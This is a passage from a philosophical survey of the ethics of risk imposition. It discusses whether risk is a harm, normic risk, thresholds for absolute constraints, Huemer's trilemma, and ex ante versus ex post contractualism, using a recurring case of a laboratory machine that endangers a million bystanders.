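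Measuring the harm of risk also raises a problem. Suppose two people face chances of 0.5 and 0.25 of the same electric shock, and both receive it. If the shock is a harm of 100 and the risk of it is a harm in proportion to its probability, they have suffered harms of 150 and 125, although the same thing happened to both. Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so each total is 100. But the shock then adds only 50 for the person who faced the higher risk and 75 for the other. Bowen finds it implausible that the same shock should do more harm to the person who was less likely to get it.

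In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues instead that risk can diminish a person's autonomy. A hidden trap takes away the option of walking safely across that spot, even if nobody steps there. Oberdiek concedes that not every risk has this effect, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives in a city.

On Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, a reviewer of his article objects that once the revolver has clicked on an empty chamber, the victim has all the options she had before. A response to the review compares a gun that will kill a man only if he stays in his chair with a contraption that will kill him only if he moves. The contraption removes far more of his options, but if he means to stay sitting, the gun is the more serious threat. Bowen adds that babies have no autonomy to restrict, and playing Russian roulette on a baby is surely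 no better than playing it on an adult. Loss of autonomy can explain at most part of what is wrong with making a neighbourhood unsafe to walk in.

Bowen concludes that risk matters morally, but not because it is harmful. This seems right. Someone who secretly reads a stranger's diary and puts it back has wronged her, even if she is no worse off. Likewise, if the laboratory's machine works, the bystanders will be unharmed but may still have a complaint.

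### Toast and roulette

A right against being put at risk seems to make ordinary life impossible. In Smith's example, someone who makes toast runs a risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Nobody has a right against their neighbours making toast, and the same goes for much driving, cooking and building.

Perhaps people have a right only against high risks. But Smith describes a case that causes trouble wherever the threshold is set. Suppose the roulette player picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in it. With six chambers in each gun, the chance of killing the sleeper is one in 600,000. A right against risks above one in 500,000 would not protect her, and if the threshold were lower, he could add more revolvers. Yet playing this on someone for fun would still be outrageous, and stopping him by force would still be permissible.

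David McCarthy accepted that people have a right against every risk, however small, but argued that others may infringe rights for good enough reasons. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take another person's medicine without asking if there is no other way to survive. Making toast, which imposes a tiny risk on others, would then be a tiny, justified infringement. Critics reply that a right means little if wanting toast is enough to justify infringing it.

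McCarthy appealed to intention to explain why low-risk roulette is so much worse than making toast. The roulette player means to put the sleeper at risk, while the person making toast does not. Smith tests this by switching the intentions. In one case, a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. In another, a spiteful man who doesn't want toast runs his toaster purely to put his neighbour at a minute risk. The roulette is still outrageous, even though the man only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger his neighbour. But it would be wrong for the spiteful man's neighbour to break his fingers, or even smash his toaster, to stop him. For risks of this kind, intention seems to make little difference.

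Nozick suggested that activities such as driving and mining differ from roulette because they have social value and are a normal part of people's lives. Smith doubts this, since making toast would be harmless even if hardly anyone did it, and roulette would be no better if it were an old custom. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, gives a related but better answer based on fair exchange. Everyone needs to impose some small risks on others, and everyone would agree to a practice in which drivers hold licences, stay sober and maintain their cars. This explains why people may drive but may not play roulette on each other. It doesn't justify the laboratory's risk, because the bystanders get nothing in exchange and Lazar does not think such practices can justify a significant risk of killing someone.

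Smith's solution is to distinguish two senses of "risk". A risk can be high because the harm is probable, or high in the sense he calls normic, because the harm would be a normal result of the act, needing no special explanation. In roulette, the bullet has to be in some chamber, and it is just as normal for it to be in the one that fires as in any other. A fatal fire caused by a toaster would need explaining, perhaps by faulty wiring and a missing smoke alarm. So even with 100,000 revolvers, roulette carries the highest possible normic risk, while making toast carries very little. Smith proposes that people have a right against high normic risks. He tentatively suggests that this right reflects the limits of responsibility, because a person is less than fully responsible for a death that also required faulty wiring.

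This handles the examples well, but it has an odd consequence. Imagine a toaster that can't catch fire but contains a randomising chip, which once in a trillion uses delivers a fatal shock to someone next door. It is far safer for the neighbours than an ordinary toaster. But a death would need no explanation beyond an unlucky draw, so on this view using the toaster would infringe the neighbours' rights, even though they would have good reason to prefer it to an ordinary one.

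The machine case raises the opposite problem. If the outcome depends on a random process inside the machine, a disaster would be a normal result, so the bystanders' rights are infringed. If a disaster would require a cracked valve, a failed alarm and a sleeping engineer, the normic risk may be low, even though the probability of disaster is still 0.1. The bystanders have little reason to care which kind of machine it is. Smith allows that people might have a separate right against high probabilities of harm, and the machine case is a good reason to add one.

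### Endangering as a kind of act

Tenenbaum starts with the person acting instead of the victim. He rejects what he calls the multiplicative model, on which the rightness of an act depends on probabilities multiplied by values. He holds that moral rules apply to types of intentional act, and that uncertainty changes which of these acts a person can perform.

Suppose a host ought to serve a vegetarian meal if his guest is vegetarian. If he doesn't know whether she is, he should ask her, even if she has lived all her life in Texas and so probably isn't. Once she has told him, he can stop investigating. But if he has no way to find out, he can't knowingly do what the rule requires. He can only try to, or hope for the best, and these are different acts with their own rules.

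The same reasoning applies to killing. Tenenbaum illustrates it with a theory that has three rules:

1. People ought not to kill.
2. They may not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good.
3. They may impose trivial risks on others to secure small goods.

The rule about endangering might permit a high-speed car chase to stop a murderer, but not one to get an apology from a driver who cut in front. The rule about trivial risks might permit a parent to take a child with a severe nut allergy to a public place. Neither rule would probably permit holding a baby out of a top-floor window to give it fresh air. Tenenbaum admits that an absolute ban on all killing is implausibly strict and uses it only to keep the example simple.

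Tenenbaum's cases about a truck driver and a short cut through farmland show why such a theory may seem to depend on a hidden calculation of risks and benefits. If the driver only wants to sell his wheat, he may not take the short cut, because he might run over a child. It certainly remains wrong in July, when the children are on holiday and more likely to be in the fields. Tenenbaum thinks it is wrong then even if the truck is carrying food to famine victims and may otherwise arrive too late. In September, during the harvest, a strictly enforced rule keeps the children out of the fields. The driver carrying the food is then required to take the short cut, and the requirement is no weaker if the famine gets worse.

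These verdicts depend on probabilities, but Tenenbaum argues that they don't require anyone to multiply. They show that an act doesn't become easier to justify when it gets more dangerous, or harder to justify when it is more likely to do good. Rules about kinds of act can respect both principles. The multiplicative model also implies that, at some exact point, a tiny change in probability makes a forbidden act permissible. Suppose someone may not shoot at an attacker because a bystander is running into the line of fire. It would be strange if aiming a millimetre further from the bystander made the shot permissible.

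Tenenbaum also describes a rescuer in a boat who sees three people drowning in each of two bays and can reach only one bay. The chance of arriving in time is 0.98 for the right bay and 0.97 for the left, so going right saves 2.94 people in expectation and going left saves 2.91. Tenenbaum thinks the rescuer may still toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, and would say the same of twenty people in each bay. But with a thousand in each, going left would save ten fewer people in expectation, and tossing a coin seems harder to defend. The small difference in probability seems unimportant in his example partly because few people are in danger.

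Tenenbaum's comparison of driving with shooting is more persuasive. He calls himself a below-average driver and a phenomenally bad shot, so giving someone a lift might be more likely to kill them than firing a few shots at them from ten metres away. Yet shooting at them counts as endangering them and driving them home does not, even if he does both for the same reason, to make his baby laugh. So neither the probability of death nor the purpose of the act seems to decide what counts as endangering. Tenenbaum can't say exactly what does, but he guesses it matters that driving is essential to so many other activities. Smith's idea may help, because a death would be a normal result of shooting at someone but not of driving them home.

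Tenenbaum's rules are about acts, but what a person knows still affects how they apply. He notes that someone who knowingly kills breaks the rule against killing even if they foresee the death without intending it. Foot's merchants therefore break it. The pharmacist with the mislabelled bottle kills unknowingly, and Tenenbaum leaves open whether someone like this has broken the rule with a good excuse or was never in a position to follow it. Either way, a defender of this view can answer Hurd's complaint about innocent and negligent killers without making the rule depend on what people intend.

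Because so much depends on what people know, it matters how easily they can lose that knowledge. Tenenbaum imagines charging children $20 to pet a llama that he knows does not spit. He then learns that one girl has an allergy that would leave her in agony for the rest of her life if a llama spat on her. He has learned nothing new about the llama, but he should no longer let her near it. Tenenbaum suggests that when the stakes rise, he may no longer know that it won't spit. Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge works this way. If it does, a laboratory with a million lives at stake might not know that its machine was harmless, even if it was almost certain.

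The actual laboratory's machine exposes each bystander to a one-in-ten chance of death, compared with one in six for the sleeping stranger, and that is clearly not trivial. Starting the machine therefore endangers people, and the staff know this before they press the button. The two laboratories with identical machines both endangered people, although only one caused a disaster. This is a large advantage over the Act view.

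Whether the act is permissible is much less clear. Two million lives are surely a very significant good, so the second of Tenenbaum's sample rules seems to allow it. But food for famine victims is a very significant good too, and it wasn't enough to justify the short cut in July. Tenenbaum gives no probabilities or numbers of victims for the farmland, so the case can't tell the laboratory what would be enough. Nor do his rules specify whether endangering a million people is a different kind of act from endangering one. (He does deny that a risk becomes acceptable merely because it is spread thinly, using the example of a virus that will almost certainly kill one unknown person.)

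### Why a riskier killing may be a worse one

Tenenbaum mainly asks what people may do before they know the outcome, while Lazar asks what difference the risk makes once somebody has died.

Allie, a demolition worker, is about to blow up a building to clear a site for development. In one case, someone has checked the building, there is no sound or movement, and the chance that anyone is inside is 0.01. In another, she hears a voice that might be a television, and the chance is 0.8. She goes ahead in both cases and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside through no fault of his own. Most philosophers would say that Allie is more to blame in the second case but does Bruce the same wrong in both. Lazar argues that the killing itself is a worse wrong when it was more likely, even in light of all the facts.

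In his argument from disrespect, he infers what Allie thinks Bruce is worth from the gamble she accepts. Let *B* be the commercial value of clearing the site and *V* the value of not killing an innocent person. If she goes ahead when the chance of killing someone is 0.8, she treats *B* as worth at least 0.8*V*, so she values not killing someone at 1.25 times *B* at most. If she goes ahead when the chance is 0.01, she may value it at up to 100 times *B*. This may still be too little, but it is far less insulting.

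The laboratory staff do much better on this test. Because the machine saves 18 people in expectation for each one it kills, they could think that killing a bystander is 18 times as bad as letting a patient die and still press the button. If the chance of disaster were instead 0.8 and the chance of a cure 0.2, the machine would save 400,000 people in expectation and kill 800,000. To press the button then, the staff would have to think that killing a bystander was at most half as bad as letting a patient die, which would plainly be disrespectful. A gambler who started the original machine to win a bet would have to value his winnings at least as much as not killing 100,000 people.

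Tenenbaum would question the inference, because it assumes that Allie multiplies the value of Bruce's life by the chance of killing him. Someone who refuses to endanger people for profit but considers a 0.01 chance trivial has not put a price on Bruce's life. The inference is still a useful warning that Allie can't excuse a 0.8 chance of killing someone by claiming to have the greatest respect for human life.

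Lazar's second argument is about security, by which he means avoiding wrongful harm reliably and not by luck. Secure people have more control over their lives, and part of being secure is that others are disposed not to harm them. When Allie presses the plunger at 0.8, she shows that she is ready to press it in every situation where the danger is that high or lower. When she presses it at 0.01, she shows that she is ready to do so in far fewer situations. Bruce's safety therefore depends more on luck in the riskier case, and Lazar counts this as a harm to Bruce in addition to his death.

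Bowen replies that it is unclear how a stranger's disposition can affect anyone's well-being. The earlier problem about the electric shocks also applies here, since two people who suffer the same death would be harmed to different degrees. But Bowen accepts that one victim could be wronged more than another without being harmed more. Lazar's argument from disrespect requires only that claim, so it seems the safer of the two arguments.

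Lazar considers the objection that the extra risk makes Allie more blameworthy without making the killing worse. He replies that someone can do wrong without being blameworthy. If Allie went ahead at 0.8 because someone had secretly given her a drug that made her reckless, she would probably be blameless, but she would have treated Bruce with just as little respect. Lazar extends the point to deliberate killing. He thinks that someone who plays roulette with a thousand-chamber gun and kills his victim has wronged her more if he loaded 999 bullets than if he loaded one. Others, including Parfit, find this hard to accept, and Lazar suggests that the malice of such an act overshadows everything else about it.

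A more serious difficulty is whose probabilities count. Lazar uses Allie's own, if they are sincere and sane. If she hears a human cry in central London and honestly mistakes it for the call of a bushbaby, a small African primate, she is being stupid but not insane. Her low estimate of the danger therefore makes the killing a lesser wrong. As under German law, an optimistic director would then be judged less harshly than a clear-sighted one if the machine failed.

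Lazar's principle applies only to risks that end in death. If Allie goes ahead at 0.8 and the building turns out to be empty, he thinks she is to blame but has wronged nobody, because there was nobody to disrespect or make insecure. By the same reasoning, the truck driver who crosses an empty field wrongs no one, though on the Endangerment view he may still have done something forbidden. The bystanders' case is different because they are really there. Lazar says that if Allie had exposed another man, Charlie, to the same risk as Bruce, and Charlie had miraculously survived, she would still have damaged his security. If the argument from security works, a million healthy people would have a complaint against the laboratory even after a successful cure.

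The bystanders could have that complaint even if the laboratory had acted permissibly overall. Lazar imagines that Allie's building is about to collapse onto a school and kill scores of children, so she could permissibly blow it up even if she knew Bruce was inside. He holds that the disrespect and the loss of security still count against the demolition, although the children's lives outweigh them. The cure would likewise have to outweigh the bystanders' complaint, among other things, but Lazar's principle does not determine how large a cure would be needed.

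## How probable must a death be before the constraint applies?

An absolute constraint on killing is easy to apply when people know what their acts will do. The surgeon in Transplant knows that operating will kill the young man, so an absolutist forbids the operation. The laboratory's staff know only that they have a 0.1 chance of killing a million people, and an absolutist has to decide whether a rule against killing covers that risk. This question has proved so hard that some philosophers treat it as a reason to give up absolute constraints.

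### Any risk, certain death, or something in between

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their main example, which Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) discuss in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody can be sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose killing him is absolutely forbidden if he isn't. How sure must a rescuer be of his guilt before shooting him?

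Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that an absolutist can answer such questions in three ways, all of them bad.

An absolutist might forbid any act that has some chance of breaking the constraint. The staff would then have to leave the machine off, but also give up making toast, which has a tiny chance of burning down a neighbour's house. Huemer's own example is an absolute duty to keep promises. People sometimes forget promises, so any act has some chance of breaking one.

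Alternatively, the constraint might apply only when the agent is certain to break it. It would then hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. A sniper's rifle may jam, and even the surgeon's victim might survive. Under this constraint, the staff could start the machine even if the chance of disaster were 0.999, provided the cure was good enough.

The obvious compromise is a risk threshold: good enough consequences can justify an act only if its risk of killing people is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.10, the risk of the original machine, and the laboratory now has two slightly safer machines for two diseases. Each has an independent 0.09 chance of killing a million bystanders. The laboratory may start either machine, since 0.09 is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one of them kills people is 1 − (0.91 × 0.91), or about 0.172, so the laboratory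 may not start both.

This breaks a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do each of two things whether or not one does the other, it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which one act changes the effects of the other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. The machines don't interact like this. A laboratory could also evade a threshold by rebuilding a forbidden machine as two permitted ones.

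The threshold might also apply to whole series of acts. Huemer tests this idea on criminal courts, because Anscombe held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. He considers a very careful legal system that convicts people only if the chance that they are innocent is below a thousandth of the threshold, which is one in 10,000 if the threshold is 0.10. If every conviction carried about that risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 0.10 after roughly 1,050 convictions, and the courts would have to close. If each juror instead had to count only the risks they had personally taken, two members of the same jury might need different amounts of evidence to convict the same defendant, because one of them had sat on a jury before.

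It is also hard to justify any particular threshold. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why going to a sports match should be fine if there is a 0.27 chance that it breaks a promise to a friend, but forbidden if the chance is 0.28. Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle of rational choice. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

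Suppose someone has tickets for a match but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. An absolutist ranks keeping a real promise best, then seeing the match when there was no promise, then, slightly worse, painting when there was no promise, and finally breaking a promise. If the chance that he promised is at least 0.5, painting dominates going to the match. If the chance is lower, painting no longer dominates, because going to the match is more likely than painting to turn out at least as well as seeing the match when there was no promise.

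This makes the threshold much less arbitrary, but one half is very high for a constraint on killing. Dominance reasoning gives the staff no reason not to start the machine at a probability of 0.1, or even 0.49. At least in this simple form, it doesn't even rule out playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger with two bullets in six chambers. It also doesn't depend on how many people might die.

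### Does it help to know one's own intentions?

The Intention view seems to avoid this problem. The staff can know that they are not trying to kill anyone even if they can't know whether anyone will die. If the constraint forbids only acting with the intention that an innocent person die, an absolutist can reject any chance of violating it without forbidding everyday acts like making toast.

Jackson and Smith replied that people can be wrong about their own intentions. Huemer adds that someone might have an unconscious intention to harm, though he thinks defenders of double effect could handle this by restricting their rule to conscious intentions. Tenenbaum thinks the reply misses the point, since a deontologist judges people by what they did intentionally, whatever they believe about it. He imagines a climber whose guilt convinces him that he dropped his colleague on purpose, when in fact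 a spasm loosened his grip. The climber hasn't broken a rule against intentional killing. This seems right about the climber, but it is less helpful to a technician who wonders, before she presses the button, whether she secretly hopes the machine will fail.

Huemer's more serious objection concerns uncertainty about the victim. Most people who accept double effect think it can be permissible to harm some people intentionally, such as enemy soldiers or murderous attackers. Suppose a soldier could do a great deal of good by shooting a man who may or may not be a civilian. The soldier knows that he intends to kill the man, but not whether the man is innocent. He therefore has to ask what chance of innocence is too high, and he faces the same three bad answers.

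A defender might say that the constraint covers only people who intend specifically to harm someone innocent. Huemer answers that the constraint could then fail to cover the terror bomber. The bomber can truthfully say that he doesn't care whether the people in the city are innocent, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. To condemn him, a defender has to say that it is enough to intend to harm people whom one has good reason to believe innocent. This raises the question of how good the reason must be.

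This objection does not apply to the machine case, because the bystanders are certainly innocent and the staff aim at none of them. On the Intention view, starting the machine therefore would not breach the constraint at any probability of death, whether 0.1 or 0.99. The view escapes Huemer's trilemma here only by leaving the question of how much risk is too much to a separate rule, proportionality, which will need its own answer.

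### What each person can object to

Aboodi and his co-authors keep the threshold but apply it to each potential victim separately. They think the threshold view can avoid the paradox if the constraint rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. As Tenenbaum explains their proposal, a soldier may kill each of a series of attackers if he is morally certain, in each case, that the attacker is an enemy combatant, even though he will probably kill an innocent person over a long war. Potential victims such as Jane and Barry each have their own claim against him, but there is no combined person, Jane-and-Barry, with a further claim about the total risk.

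This works for the courts, because a careful legal system exposes each defendant to only a small risk of wrongful punishment, even though it is almost certain to punish some innocent person eventually. It also works for the two safer machines, as long as they threaten different bystanders. If they threaten the same million people, each bystander faces a combined risk of 0.172, and the paradox returns. Huemer makes this point about any threshold for individuals, but grants that such cases are rarer.

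The proposal clearly implies that the constraint applies to the original machine, which is a fairly attractive verdict. A one-in-ten chance of killing someone is far from moral certainty that he will be safe, so every bystander has a sufficient objection. The constraint would apply even if there were one bystander instead of a million.

The trouble comes when the risk to each person is tiny. In Tenenbaum's virus case, a man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes. The drive will release a virus that is virtually certain to kill one person somewhere in the world, but each person's chance of being the victim is about one in seven billion. If that chance threatened only his personal trainer, he could ignore it. Surely he may not ignore it here, although no individual faces any greater risk than the trainer would. Tenenbaum points out that if someone dies, that person will have been wronged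 in a way the driver must have anticipated. (Huemer has a military example in which a limit on each person's risk favours destroying a random city over a small chance of shooting one civilian.)

### Knowledge instead of probability

Perhaps the constraint depends on what people know, rather than on a numerical threshold of probability. Isaacs (2014), in *Duty and knowledge*, explores a rule that Tarsney summarises roughly as follows: people may take a morally risky option only if they know that it would not be an act of a forbidden kind. According to Lazar, Isaacs doesn't endorse the view. The rule doesn't forbid everything, since people know many things without being certain of them. For example, someone who puts bread in a toaster ordinarily knows that this won't kill the neighbours.

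The staff don't know that the machine will spare the bystanders, so on this rule they may not start it, however many patients it would save. An absolutist may want that verdict, but the rule probably forbids much safer machines too. Many philosophers think that people can't know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose. If so, the rule would also forbid a machine with a random mechanism that killed people once in a trillion uses, since the staff couldn't know that this use wasn't the fatal one.

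Tenenbaum agrees that knowledge suits deontology better than probability does, but he objects to making it part of the rule. If his dinner host had to serve vegetarian food only to guests he knew were vegetarian, a host who loved meat could avoid phoning his guests so as not to learn what they eat. Tenenbaum thinks knowledge matters because it limits which acts are open to people. The laboratory's staff can't set out to cure the disease harmlessly, only to endanger people in the hope of a cure, and a separate rule covers endangering people in that way.

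This also avoids the need to add probabilities together in some cases. Suppose a person may kill a culpable attacker in self-defence but may not kill anybody else. If a soldier knows that each of two attackers is culpable, he may shoot both. Tenenbaum admits that the problem returns in another form. Early in a long war, the soldier may know each time that he is shooting at a culpable aggressor. He also knows that he will make a mistake sooner or later, so he can't know that he will never kill a civilian. If he considers the whole war before joining up, the rule seems to forbid him to fight, but if he considers one shot at a time, he seems to do nothing wrong. It would be absurd for the answer to depend on which way he thought about it.

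### When several acts count as one

Tenenbaum's solution is to give up Huemer's principle about two rights. He thinks a series of acts can be wrong even though each act in it would be permissible, because carrying out the series is itself an act, and it may be a different kind of act from its parts.

His example is a man who takes his dog to work, knowing that one of his colleagues is allergic but not which one. The colleague will have a reaction only if she gets stuck in a lift with the dog, which is very unlikely, so he may bring it. Then he becomes the lift operator. Each trip is as safe as before, but he now spends all day in the lift with the dog, and sooner or later the lift will break down with her inside. If this had happened on one of his occasional trips, he could have apologised for a tragic coincidence, but as the lift operator he has no such excuse. He may still bring the dog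 in once in a while, though, and no particular trip makes the series wrong.

Tenenbaum finds the same pattern in ordinary prudence. Someone can sensibly cycle through dangerous traffic to a concert but, after getting a job at the venue, sensibly decide against cycling there every day for ten years.

In other cases, dividing up the risk makes no moral difference. Firing a gun at Mary once, with bullets in four of its six chambers, gives a 0.667 chance of shooting her. Firing six guns at her once each, with one bullet in each gun, gives a 0.665 chance and is obviously no better. But setting up a criminal justice system is a different act from convicting a particular defendant and has different aims, so Tenenbaum thinks different rules may apply to it.

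The laboratory's staff therefore can't excuse a programme by considering its machines one at a time. If they plan to start ten machines, each with an independent 0.09 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.61, and they know they are carrying out the whole plan. This result is sensible, and a simple risk threshold can't produce it without also requiring the courts to close.

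But Tenenbaum has no general test for when a series counts as an act of a different kind, and the laboratory case depends heavily on that question. His tolerance of a few exceptions is also much easier to accept when the worst outcome is an allergic reaction. A single exception with a machine at 0.09 might kill a million people. The idea of a series doesn't help with the original machine, which the staff start only once. They still need to know whether two million lives are enough to justify endangering a million.

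### Keeping the constraint absolute

Huemer argues that all the natural absolutist answers are bad, but there could be less natural ones. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, uses a formal model of moral theories to look for them. The model confirms much of Huemer's complaint. Any absolutist theory that judges an act only by its own risk needs a fixed threshold, and a fixed threshold causes trouble even when nobody combines acts. Suppose the machine is about to start by itself, and the staff can choose only between a setting with a 0.2 chance of disaster and one with a 0.6 chance. A threshold of 0.10 forbids both and gives them no reason to prefer the safer one.

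Lee-Stronach proves that two other kinds of rule avoid these problems while staying absolute when the facts are certain. One ranks options first by how well they can be expected to respect the constraint, and then, only to break ties, by the good they do. It never forbids every option, because at least one always ranks highest on respecting the constraint. But if leaving the machine off is even slightly less likely to kill anyone, the staff must leave it off, however many patients there are and whether the risk is 0.1 or one in a billion. In practice, this rule comes very close to forbidding any avoidable risk.

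The other rule caps how much good can count against a constraint. Each additional benefit adds less than the one before, and the total never reaches the weight of the constraint. Suppose not killing someone has a weight of 100, and no amount of good can count for more than 60. Then no good can justify killing a person. But a 0.1 chance of killing one person has a weight of only 10, which a large enough good can outweigh.

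With a million bystanders, the result depends on how killings add up. If each killing has a weight of 100, a 0.1 chance of killing a million people has a weight of 10 million, while the cure still can't count for more than 60. The staff would have to leave the machine off even if the disease threatened everyone else on Earth. A 0.1 chance of killing six people would be enough to match the ceiling of 60. If the ceiling rose with the number of people at risk, the staff might be allowed to start the machine, but defenders of the theory would then need to explain why endangering more people makes the good count for more.

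Lee-Stronach defends both rules by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If someone makes a whole society happy by having an innocent child tortured, perhaps the happiness counts little or not at all in favor of the act. This is plausible when the wrong produces the benefit, but less so for the machine, which cures people only when it kills nobody, so no wrongful killing reduces the value of the cure.

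In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn reject as untenable the idea that a life is infinitely more important than minor ailments and inconveniences, and then consider a similar ceiling for them. It is much easier to believe that the ten-millionth headache adds almost nothing than that the two-millionth life does.

### Giving the constraint a finite weight

Huemer recommends giving up absolute constraints. He measures the weight of a reason against an act by the amount of some simple good needed to outweigh it. If the certainty of killing someone gives a reason of finite weight *W* against an act, then a probability *p* of killing someone gives a reason of weight *p* × *W*. On this approach a moderate deontologist needs no separate risk threshold, because the amount of good needed to justify a killing that is sure to happen determines the amount needed to justify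 any smaller chance of one.

The rule also removes the paradox about pairs of acts. If killing one bystander counts as much as failing to save ten patients, the reason against starting each of the two safer machines is equivalent to 0.09 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 900,000, lives not saved. Each machine saves an expected 1.82 million people. Both figures double for the pair, so if it is right to start each machine, it is right to start both.

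With a weight of 10, the staff may start the original machine as well. But ten is a low weight for a deontologist. Suppose someone thinks it takes a thousand saved lives to justify killing one person. It would then take 100 million saved lives to justify a 0.1 chance of killing a million people, and the machine saves only 1.8 million in expectation. The disease would have to threaten more than about 111 million people before the staff could start the machine. With two million patients, the chance of disaster would have to fall to about one in 500, assuming the machine cures the disease whenever it doesn't fail. So a moderate can firmly reject this gamble without believing in absolute constraints.

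However, a high weight gives awkward results for small risks. If making toast has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a neighbour, a weight of 1,000 makes that chance as bad as losing a millionth of a life, or about 40 minutes of an eighty-year one. Few people value toast that highly, so the weight would count against making it. A moderate could reply that the neighbours make toast too, so everyone gains from accepting such risks, but that reply relies on something beyond the product of *p* and *W*.

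Lazar defends the same way of discounting for probability. In *In dubious battle* (2018), he argues that a threshold for killing modelled on "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles, and that decision theory is more promising for deontologists. Elsewhere he gives a reason to distrust rules that ignore improbable outcomes. If a firefighter may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.01, she can divide "the wind changes" into many precise changes of speed and direction, each below 0.01, and ignore them all. Barrington makes a similar objection in *Deontological decision theory* (2022). The staff could do the same with the machine by listing twenty ways it might fail, each with a probability of 0.005. The objection doesn't refute a threshold on the total chance of killing someone, which stays at 0.1 however they divide it.

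Lazar also has to explain what people may do after weighing everything. On one rule he proposes, an act is permissible if no alternative is expectedly better, or if every better alternative would demand too much of the agent or is better only because it benefits the agent. Pressing a button demands very little of the staff, so if they give killing a weight of 10, the rule requires them to start the machine. Many deontologists would find that hard to accept. Lazar also offers a looser rule that separates reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. Under that rule, saving the patients might justify the gamble without making it a duty.

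In all these calculations, a chance of killing a million people counts exactly a million times as much as the same chance of killing one. Huemer's formula doesn't require this, because *W* could be the weight of the whole massacre. A deontologist who rejects adding up lives in Transplant may not want to add up killings here either.

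## Does spreading the risk over many people change anything?

The laboratory's machine kills all the bystanders or none of them. Suppose the laboratory also has a lottery machine. It has the same 0.9 chance of ending the disease, but it always kills exactly 100,000 of the million bystanders, whom it picks at random. Both machines expose each bystander to a 0.1 chance of death, and both kill 100,000 people in expectation. Yet the original machine will most likely kill nobody, while anyone who starts the lottery machine knows that 100,000 people will die. (Independent risks work almost like a lottery. If each bystander had a separate 0.1 chance of dying, the death toll would almost certainly fall between 99,000 and 101,000.)

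A moderate deontologist who multiplies the weight of a killing by its probability has equally strong reasons not to start each machine. Whether that is right depends on whether we should judge a risky act by each person's prospects or by what will happen to people in the end.

### Prospects and outcomes

Most of the debate about this has been among contractualists. On Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is right if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it, and people may object to a principle only on their own behalf. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, recounts Scanlon's example of a worker suffering agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none has a complaint nearly as strong as his, and contractualists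 don't add the small complaints together.

Contractualists disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will be harmed. The ex ante view bases each person's complaint on their prospects before the outcome is known, so a complaint against a 10% chance of death is a tenth as strong as one against certain death. The ex post view bases complaints on what happens to people in each possible outcome, whoever those people turn out to be.

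Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example about a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the three options:

- The first vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- The third saves 999,000 children unharmed but cannot work for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors know.

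An ex post contractualist chooses the first vaccine, because some children will die with either of the others, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first, and the first to the third. To argue for this, he considers one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for her and the second 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same is true of every other child. The doctors could tell even the parents of a child who died that their choice had been the best one for that child, given what the doctors knew.

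This argument is persuasive for vaccines, but it can't justify either of the laboratory's machines, because neither is in any bystander's interest. An ex ante contractualist has to compare complaints instead. Leaving the machine off deprives each patient of a 0.9 chance of survival, while starting it exposes each bystander to a 0.1 chance of death. Unless being killed counts more than nine times as much as not being saved, the patient's complaint is stronger, and the staff should start whichever machine they have. The number of people on each side doesn't affect this comparison, so by the same reasoning the staff could start the lottery machine, and kill 100,000 people for certain, to give a single patient a 0.9 chance of living.

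### Replies from ex post contractualists

Rüger argues that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in boxes, 25 of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with a permanent but fairly minor disfigurement. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will save her. In a second version, the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view therefore lets the person in the ordinary box die.

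Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter. The result also depends on how many hostages there are, so the ex ante view seems to let many small harms outweigh a death, which contractualists wanted to avoid. Frick could reply that every hostage, if asked beforehand, would have wanted this choice, which is a serious reply but one the laboratory can't use. Suppose the lottery machine has already chosen its victims and sealed their names in an envelope. While it stays closed, each bystander has a complaint against a 0.1 chance of death. If somebody opens it, 100,000 people have a complaint against certain death. It is hard to believe that the staff could make the killing easier to justify by leaving the envelope closed.

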